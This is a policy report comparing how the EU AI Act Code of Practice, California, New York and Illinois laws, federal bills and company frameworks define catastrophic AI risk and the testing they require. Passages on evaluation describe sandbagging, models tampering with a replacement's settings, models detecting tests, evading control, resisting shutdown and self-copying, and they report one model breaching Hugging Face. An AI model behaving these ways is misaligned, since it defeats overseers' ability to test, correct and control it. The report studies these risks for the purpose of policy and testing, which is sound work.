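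Next, the provider studies the nature and sources of each listed risk. Three characteristics, taken from Article 3(65), are essential for a risk to be systemic: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Other characteristics only strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, such as harm that moves faster than safeguards can respond or is hard to reverse. The sources can be a model's abilities, its tendencies (such as discriminatory bias), or the circumstances of its use, including the number of users and the amount of human oversight.

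Suppose a company's model underlies many recruitment tools, and its staff find that the model ranks applicants from one ethnic group below equally qualified applicants from other groups. The bias is a risk to a fundamental right, and it could spread through every tool built on the model. If older and weaker models show the same bias, the company can argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it off the list. But if the bias arises because the new model can infer ethnicity from subtle clues that earlier models missed, that argument fails and the company has to carry out a full assessment.

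### The dispute over the list of risks

The first draft, from November 2024, listed the present four systemic risks plus two others, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had cut the main list to the present four and moved discrimination and other threats to rights to a separate list of risks for potential consideration. The final chapter describes automated AI research as a possible cause of loss of control, and includes discrimination among the examples that companies draw on in their wider search for risks.

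Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected in March 2025 that companies could now treat risks to fundamental rights and democracy as optional. The text of the Act partly supports this objection, since Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights alongside public health and public security without ranking them. A company also has a conflict of interest when it decides whether discrimination by its own model is systemic, because finding that it is would create more work and might delay the release.

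Supporters of a short list can cite the same article, which limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced abilities. Discrimination by software long predates frontier models. It also depends heavily on how a customer uses a model, so testing the model alone may reveal little about whether a particular bank or employer will treat people unfairly.

Some risks are also hard to measure by capability. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable levels of capability and decide which are acceptable. This is fairly straightforward for hacking, where a model either breaks into a test network or does not. But a more capable model isn't necessarily more discriminatory, so a scale of capability would be a poor measure of bias. The European Commission chapter partly addresses this problem by allowing other criteria for risks outside the four when capability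 levels are unsuitable.

A longer list of risks would also cost more to assess, because each added risk needs its own scenarios, evaluations and severity estimate, and usually outside evaluators. With a fixed budget, a company that had to assess ten risks might examine each less carefully than it now examines each of the four.

The short list would be easier to defend if other rules already covered discrimination. The Act has separate requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many recruitment tools, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones them to December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, companies' search for further risks under the Code matters more than its drafters could have expected. The four risks are a reasonable minimum, but how much the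 rest of Article 3(65) influences testing depends on how readily the AI Office challenges a company that finds no further risks.

### From scenarios to evaluations

For each risk on its list, a signatory writes scenarios describing how the model could lead to harm, deciding how many it needs and how detailed to make them. It then gathers information that is not specific to the model, from sources such as scientific literature, incident databases, and interviews with experts or members of the public. In risk modelling, it uses the scenarios and this information to trace pathways from the model to the harm. Finally, it must estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

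One of the chapter's sample formats for this estimate pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. This format is the closest the chapter comes to setting a severity threshold, and companies do not have to use it.

Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, for which the European Commission chapter requires at least state-of-the-art methods. Its examples range from question sets and red-teaming to uplift studies and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it. Companies can choose among these methods, but they must include some open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed set of tasks. A company that only repeated last year's benchmarks would not meet this requirement and could easily miss an ability that last year's models lacked.

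The evaluations must meet three standards. Internal validity means the result is right for the test itself, with a large enough sample and no test questions in the model's training data. External validity means the result predicts behaviour outside the test well. Reproducibility means other people can repeat the work and get consistent results. A hacking test on a network with no defenders might have high internal validity and reproducibility but low external validity.

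The company must also make sure its tests don't underestimate the model's abilities. Testers have to match the skill of a likely wrongdoer and give the model the tools it would have in expected use. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. If the decision to release the model depends on safeguards, the company has to test those too, including against users who try to trick the model or retrain it.

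These rules lead to different tests for different risks. For cyber offence, a company might measure how often its model can break into a realistic network. For loss of control, the company also needs to know how the model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Testers might give the model a long office task that reveals a newer model will replace it the next day, give it access to the replacement's settings, and check whether it changes them. A model that could change the settings but never did in any run would show the capability without the tendency, though testers would have to consider whether it had detected that it was being tested.

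Testing starts during development and can continue after release. A signatory must carry out lighter evaluations at points it sets in advance, such as after a certain amount of training computation. At a minimum, it must complete the full assessment before putting the model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if the earlier conclusion becomes unreliable, for example because of new tools or further training.

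### Outside evaluators

Qualified outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must normally test the model for systemic risks before release. The European Commission chapter defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk and proper information security. The company must give them enough time, information and access, and may not store or analyse their tests without permission.

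A company can release its model without outside testing if it searches early for qualified evaluators and still fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. One suggested way to search is a public call open for 20 business days. The exception is practical because few groups may have the skills and security to handle, say, nuclear weapons questions. But the company both runs the search and judges who is qualified, so it could avoid outside testing by making little effort to find evaluators.

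After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms make it harder for a company to suppress an embarrassing result, although the public is already using the model by then.

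### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Each signatory must write down how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, in a safety framework that it gives to the AI Office. For each of the four specified risks, the signatory defines "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

A company might set three tiers for cyber offence. A first-tier model can solve beginners' hacking exercises, a second-tier model can find flaws in ordinary business software, and a third-tier model can take over a well-defended network without help. If tests put a new model in the second tier, the company must explain which safeguards that tier requires and why they make the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.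 If the model got most of the way into a well-defended network in tests, for instance, the company might apply the third tier's safeguards early.

The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. This gives the regulator some warning before models develop dangerous abilities.

The Code lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. CSET noted this weakness but argued that companies cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release, because they define their criteria in advance. This protection is limited, because companies may update their frameworks if they record what changed and why, and final internal approval can come as late as two weeks before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore relax a risk tier shortly before a release, though it would have to give the AI Office the new framework and its reasons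 for the change within five business days of approving it.

If the company decides that the risk is unacceptable, it must not proceed with developing the model, using it internally or selling it. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

### The model report and the exemptions

The signatory must send the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. The report must include all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from the outside evaluators. The samples help officials check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability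 or something else, such as the model refusing to answer. The company also describes how it looked for risks beyond the four, so officials can question a decision to leave one out.

The EU regulator receives the detailed evidence, but signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticised this condition for limiting outside scrutiny. California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments.

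The European Commission chapter contains several exemptions, which the table sets out.

| Requirement | When a signatory is exempt or has more freedom |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the company could not appoint qualified evaluators |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | The model is "similarly safe or safer" |
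| Security measures against theft | The model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download |
| Model report by the release date | Up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Full detail in the report | Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may give less |
| Updated report every six months for the most capable models | The model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk |
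| Published summary of the report | The model is "similarly safe or safer", or a summary is not necessary to assess or reduce the risks |

A model is "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it scores no higher than an earlier reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model may be one that has gone through the Code's full assessment. It may also be one that has not, if it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 and the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exemption spares companies from repeating expensive tests on minor models, but it relies on the assumption that the older model was safe.

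### Who signed

CSET reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code and that Meta would not sign. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included those four as well as Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Meta still has to meet the duties in Article 55 for any model that qualifies. It must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and officials may well compare them with the Code. But it has not promised to assess the four specified risks as the Code describes, or to let outside evaluators test its models. Signing therefore mainly changes how much a company commits to in advance.

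### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Its main enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

When investigating a provider, the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with it. The Commission can demand documents and further information. If these are insufficient to judge compliance, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or have independent experts do so, rather than rely on the company's own tests. The Commission can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code.

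The Commission can then request that the provider reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to comply with such a request can be fined.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with €100 million up to €15 million. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but it doesn't have to show that anyone suffered harm, so skipping a required evaluation could be enough. Breaking a commitment in the Code isn't listed as a separate ground for a fine, but the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

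In the text that AGORA reproduces, the Act's article on corrective measures lets the Commission ask providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover general duties such as documentation. It does not mention Article 55, which requires model evaluations. If a company skipped its biology tests, the Commission could fine it, but would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern before using its clearest power to order corrective steps. This could slow officials down when they need the evidence the missing tests would have provided.

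### The amendments of July 2026

The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law does not change the definition of systemic risk, the 10^25 presumption, Article 55 or the main enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

The original Act allowed the Commission to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. The European Parliament and Council later removed that power, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission still assesses whether the Code is adequate and publishes its conclusion. If it finds the Code inadequate, it can still write common rules, which would bind even companies that never signed the Code.

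The amendments also widen the AI Office's powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The AI Office now generally supervises a product as well as its underlying model when the same company or group develops both. This would usually include a chatbot made by the model's developer. For such products, the AI Office can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties on companies that obstruct it.

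Lawmakers also addressed one kind of harm from the Code's list of examples separately, by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban applies even if the harm isn't specific to the most advanced models, whereas a provider could use that argument to claim that the harm isn't a systemic risk.

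## What is a catastrophic risk under US state laws and federal proposals?

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. In all three, a risk is catastrophic only if it combines many victims, or a large loss of property, with one of three listed kinds of behaviour by the model. None of the laws specifies a test that a developer must run. Federal bills would use the definition for a different purpose, and some would define the danger differently.

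### California's definition

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

In the act's text, as AGORA reproduces it, this harm must arise "from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following":

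- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so an attack that kills 20 people and seriously injures 31 is large enough. Casualties and property damage are counted separately, so an incident that seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property reaches neither threshold. Property can be intangible, such as data, but under all three state laws a fall in the value of shares does not count.

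The definition concerns what might happen, so a developer has to apply it before anyone is hurt. The act sets no probability threshold for a "material" risk. Under the act, the risk can come from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", which includes dangers that arise before release. For example, a thief might copy a model from the developer's servers, or a model that only the company's own engineers use might escape their control.

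The act has three exclusions: publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity, and harm involving other software if the model's own contribution was not material.

The act's whistleblower protections use a second version of the definition, which refers to any "foundation model" of a frontier developer, not only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An employee who assesses safety risks could therefore report a danger from a smaller model that the company doesn't have to cover in its published framework.

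### Why both parts must be met

The word "involving" joins the size of the harm to the list of behaviours, so a risk has to satisfy both. Several summaries obscure this. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* says that the two laws set high thresholds and define catastrophic risk "to also include additional model behaviors". The statute does not support that reading, under which the risk of a model evading its developer's control would count even if nobody could be hurt.

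Other summaries leave out the behaviours. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for senators, describes catastrophic risks as "events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which also omits serious injuries. This description would include accidents that the act does not cover. For example, if engineers relied on a model's faulty calculations for a bridge that then collapsed and killed 60 people, the collapse would fit the summary's description. It would fall outside the act's definition because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime unsupervised or evade anyone's control.

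The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, uses the same shorthand in its opening summary. A later passage matches the statute. It gives the two figures and states that "such harm must arise from a single incident" in which the model does one of the three things.

### Where the figures came from

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", which included mass casualties from CBRN weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too. The bill did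 not say how many people had to be harmed for an event to count as "mass casualties".

| Text | Term | Casualties | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| California SB 53, version of 8 July 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
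| California SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill with a similar name, still uses the older figures, setting the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion.

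The definition mattered more in SB 1047 than it does in SB 53, because SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence, and he convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on them. SB 53 draws on the group's June 2025 report.

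The July 2025 version of SB 53 had a higher casualty figure but was broader in most other ways. The Assembly committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows that the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a thousand separate frauds by a model might have counted as one scheme. The model also had to show a "dangerous capability", such as the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have covered a human hacker using the model as a tool. The crimes included any serious or violent felony, and a model needed only to act "with limited human intervention".

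By 5 September, the casualty threshold had fallen from 100 to 50, which widened the definition. Nearly every other change narrowed it. These changes removed the references to a scheme and a course of conduct, limited cyberattacks to those in which the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and added the three exclusions.

The committee's September analysis says the changes that narrowed the definition were meant "to address opposition concerns", but it does not explain why the casualty figure halved or why the damage threshold was $1 billion. The July analysis says just that the "high threshold" then in the bill would capture "only the most dire situations". Supporters may have accepted a narrower range of causes in return for a lower casualty threshold, but neither analysis mentions such a bargain. The figures look more like a political judgement about what "catastrophic" means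 than the result of a calculation.

The reasons for the choice of behaviours are better documented. The working group had advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee argued that each behaviour on the list had previously required expert knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could combine that information and guide the person through making such a pathogen. The same reasoning explains why the act excludes information already public.

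The argument fits weapons and cyberattacks well, but it fits theft and assault less well because people have never needed expertise to commit them. The committee also mentions that a model could act with little or no human prompting. That possibility is new for theft and assault, and it probably explains the requirement that nobody be supervising the model.

### How New York came to copy California

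New York's legislature passed its version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after agreeing changes with legislators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection at signing that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her opening proposal in the negotiations copied SB 53 almost word for word, and that legislators then won back a handful of stronger measures. Hochul signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026.

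The amended act repeals the original text and adopts California's definition, with the same figures, behaviours and exclusions. The minimum number of victims fell from 100 to more than 50. The causal link also became easier to establish. Gluck notes that the earlier bill referred to harm being a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and to those activities being a "substantial factor" in the harm. Now the model need only "materially contribute" to the harm.

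The differences lie mostly in what surrounds the definition:

- A large developer's framework must describe its methods "in detail". An early version of SB 53 had asked for "specific detail", but California's final act asks only for a description.
- The law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities doing academic research.
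- Large developers must file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the scheme.
- The state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules.
- Fines can reach $3 million for a repeat violation, against a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

The words "in detail" could affect testing more than the others. If a developer wrote only that it "evaluates biological risks using appropriate methods", New York's attorney general would have a stronger argument than California's that the document does not comply. Gluck doubts that another small change, from how a developer "approaches" its tasks to how it "handles" them, makes a practical difference.

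The two states also differ in how they might keep the law up to date. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the act covers. It does not have to do the same for the definition of catastrophic risk, and no official has the specific task of telling the legislature if that definition's figure of 50 people turns out to be badly chosen.

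### What Illinois added

Illinois copied the definition too, in a bill that passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states.

The Illinois law's main addition is an annual audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The July 2025 amendments to California's SB 53 would have introduced a similar requirement from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but legislators removed it before the final vote.

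The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

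Illinois also requires developers to publish the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare. Both Illinois's law and California's SB 53 require an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists this as an Illinois improvement on California's law.

### What developers have to test

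Gluck observes that neither California's nor New York's law explicitly requires specific tests, which leaves open how much testing is enough. According to the committee's September analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks.

The duty to test therefore comes indirectly, through the framework that a large developer publishes and must follow. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds and how the developer applies safeguards, reviews its assessments before a release, uses third parties, and manages risks from its internal use of models.

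The July amendments added thresholds to the bill. The earlier text asked companies to describe their "testing procedures". In its July analysis, the committee argued that this was not enough, because readers learn little from tests unless they know what result would cause concern. It cited Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's statement that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Outside experts could check such claims by testing models against the same thresholds.

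The final act kept the thresholds but dropped much of the detail about tests. Its ten topics do not include testing procedures as such. Companies no longer have to disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, how long outside evaluators had access to a model before release, or what limits the company placed on those evaluators. They only have to state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and a company could state that it involved none.

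The three behaviours still give a rough guide to what a developer should examine. To test for expert-level help with weapons, a developer could run an uplift trial or have an expert review the model's advice. To test for unsupervised crime, it could have the model work alone on a task such as breaking into a network. To test for evading control, it could check whether the model gets around monitoring or resists being shut down. A developer that followed only the state definition would have less reason to measure how much the model helps a human hacker, and no reason to test it for bias or political manipulation.

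A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. On a plain reading, a developer could drop an expensive biology trial, release a model without it, and tell the public up to 30 days later. The duty to justify the change may discourage this. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about risk may also discourage it, although the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

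State laws also address models that never reach the public. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. An earlier version would have made developers publish these assessments, but the summaries are now confidential. New York and Illinois have similar rules. All three states also require reports of certain harmful events, which they call critical safety incidents.

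Smaller companies have much lighter duties. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million a year must publish basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. It doesn't have to publish a framework or any risk assessment.

An Illinois audit will make it harder for a company to break the commitments in its framework, but it won't set a minimum for what those commitments must be. If a framework commits a developer to an uplift trial with 60 novices before each release, and its staff quietly run the trial with 12, an auditor with access to the records should notice. If the framework had promised only "suitable biology evaluations", the trial with 12 people might well pass. The law requires the auditor to check whether the company complied with its framework, but not to test the model or judge whether it is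 safe.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of that revenue, and for the largest companies the share is far smaller.

### The dispute over the narrow scope

In a letter quoted in the Senate committee's analysis, Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, and allied groups defended the bill's modest demands, calling them "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They wrote that the bill would help gather evidence about dangers for which the evidence was still, in the working group's words, "unclear but growing". A law that prescribes tests could commit companies to the wrong ones if nobody yet knows which tests predict a disaster.

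Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also supported the bill. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and argued that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. That argument is a reasonable case for making voluntary promises binding, but a weaker one for letting each company decide how much to promise, since the same competition gives companies a reason to promise less.

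The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that the law was too narrow and should depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's revenue. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built an influential model with a small organisation. The working group had similarly warned about thresholds based on a company's size. The trade groups also objected to $1 million fines for what might be paperwork errors, and wanted the law to state that a developer is not responsible for models that others have substantially modified.

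The act acknowledges in its opening findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But the revenue limit also spares start-ups the cost of compliance, as legislators intended.

Another criticism concerns the kinds of harm SB 53 covers. The committee's September analysis notes that deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and worker displacement have already had real-world effects, while it describes large-scale malicious use and loss of control as less established. SB 53 covers only the second group. That choice is easier to defend if one sees the act as a warning system for rare disasters, because existing discrimination and privacy laws already address some everyday harms, while few laws address an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

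The change to the cyberattack route is harder to justify. A hospital that loses its computer systems suffers the same harm whether a model attacked it alone or a criminal directed every step. The July text covered both cases, and the September analysis gives no specific reason for dropping attacks directed by a criminal. Companies may still test whether their models help with such attacks because the EU's Code of Practice or their own frameworks call for it.

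The law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for checking that a developer follows its own framework. The states' attorneys general can sue, but they first have to find out that something is wrong, probably from a whistleblower, a journalist or the company itself. From 2028, the Illinois audits should give officials in both states some evidence, because developers have to publish the redacted reports.

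### Federal proposals

A federal law could replace parts of the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. California and New York also let their officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's rules on incident reports. Illinois allows this for its whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

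Anthropic told California's legislators in 2025 that frontier AI safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level". In June 2026 it proposed a federal framework that listed four risks. The company was also circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk would then have a much more direct effect than in California, where officials cannot block a model on that ground.

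Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. One of their concerns was that evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic responded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Other federal bills rely less on a count of victims. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. California's act does not make government testing compulsory. The federal bill covers loss of control, the use of AI as a weapon by adversaries, the erosion of civil liberties and damage to labour markets, so it is closer to the EU's broad idea of systemic risk than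 to California's definition.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further by outlawing AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI. Under such a law, the most important tests would show whether a system has one of the forbidden traits, and developers would have to run them well before a model was ready for release.

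## How do AI companies define severe harm in their own frameworks?

AI companies also promise to prevent "severe" or "catastrophic" harm, but they define it differently. OpenAI sets a threshold of thousands of victims, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta describe the harm in words rather than numbers. Since laws began to define these harms, OpenAI and Anthropic have each kept two documents, one to satisfy regulators and one for the company's own policy, and some dangers appear in only one of them.

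### OpenAI's figures and criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, these thresholds are 40 and 200 times those in the state laws. OpenAI's definition is otherwise wider, because economic damage would normally include lost output as well as lost property, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident.

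OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and adds that its other safeguards deal with smaller harms. The definition's main use is in choosing which abilities to watch. OpenAI measures an ability before each major release, as what it calls a Tracked Category, only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
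- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model leads to harm of the size in the definition.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

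A model that helps a novice make a known pathogen meets the criteria fairly easily. A slow loss of public trust in news might not meet the last criterion, however many people it affected, and would probably have difficulty meeting the second. The net-new criterion is looser than it first appears. Criminals have run extortion campaigns for decades, but one that used to require a skilled team and now requires a single amateur could still count as new.

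The measurability criterion is the most debatable. It is practical, because a company can't apply a threshold it can't check, but it also means that OpenAI may track a well-understood danger more closely than a worse one that nobody yet knows how to test. To address this, OpenAI keeps a second list, the Research Categories, for abilities that might lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. It promises to develop threat models and tests for these abilities and may later move them to the first list.

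In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks three categories of AI capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on itself). Each category has a "High" threshold, at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it also requires safeguards during development.

The figures in the definition don't appear in these thresholds. The High level in biology, which concerns help for novices, is the same whether the likely toll is 200 people or 20,000. At the Critical level, though, OpenAI warns that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths.

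Self-improvement fits the definition least well. OpenAI argues that very fast progress could outpace its oversight and have severe consequences that are hard to predict. This is a reasonable concern, but it doesn't explain how self-improvement would lead to thousands of deaths. The Critical threshold for this category is based on speed. A model can reach it by making a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

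### How OpenAI's framework has changed

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework replaced an earlier category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category and moved two other parts of the old category to the research list: a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and its ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources.

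OpenAI also stopped covering manipulation in its framework. According to Fortune (2025), the company said it would instead address those risks through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring for violations after release. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune reported that it would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar.

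By August 2026, OpenAI had found early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In that case, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development but only partly halted it. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads had stopped, but those that met a stricter security standard continued.

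The slowdown also came after another unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI based the decision on Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Critical threshold didn't require OpenAI to estimate how many people an attack might hurt or how much it might cost.

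OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" its framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite and noted that most of the framework dates from 2023. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 thresholds when it classified Astra.

### Anthropic's "plain meaning"

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, says in a footnote that "catastrophic risk" refers generally to the worst harms that advanced AI might cause. Its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses the term "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition", and names California's SB 53 as one of the laws it deals with elsewhere.

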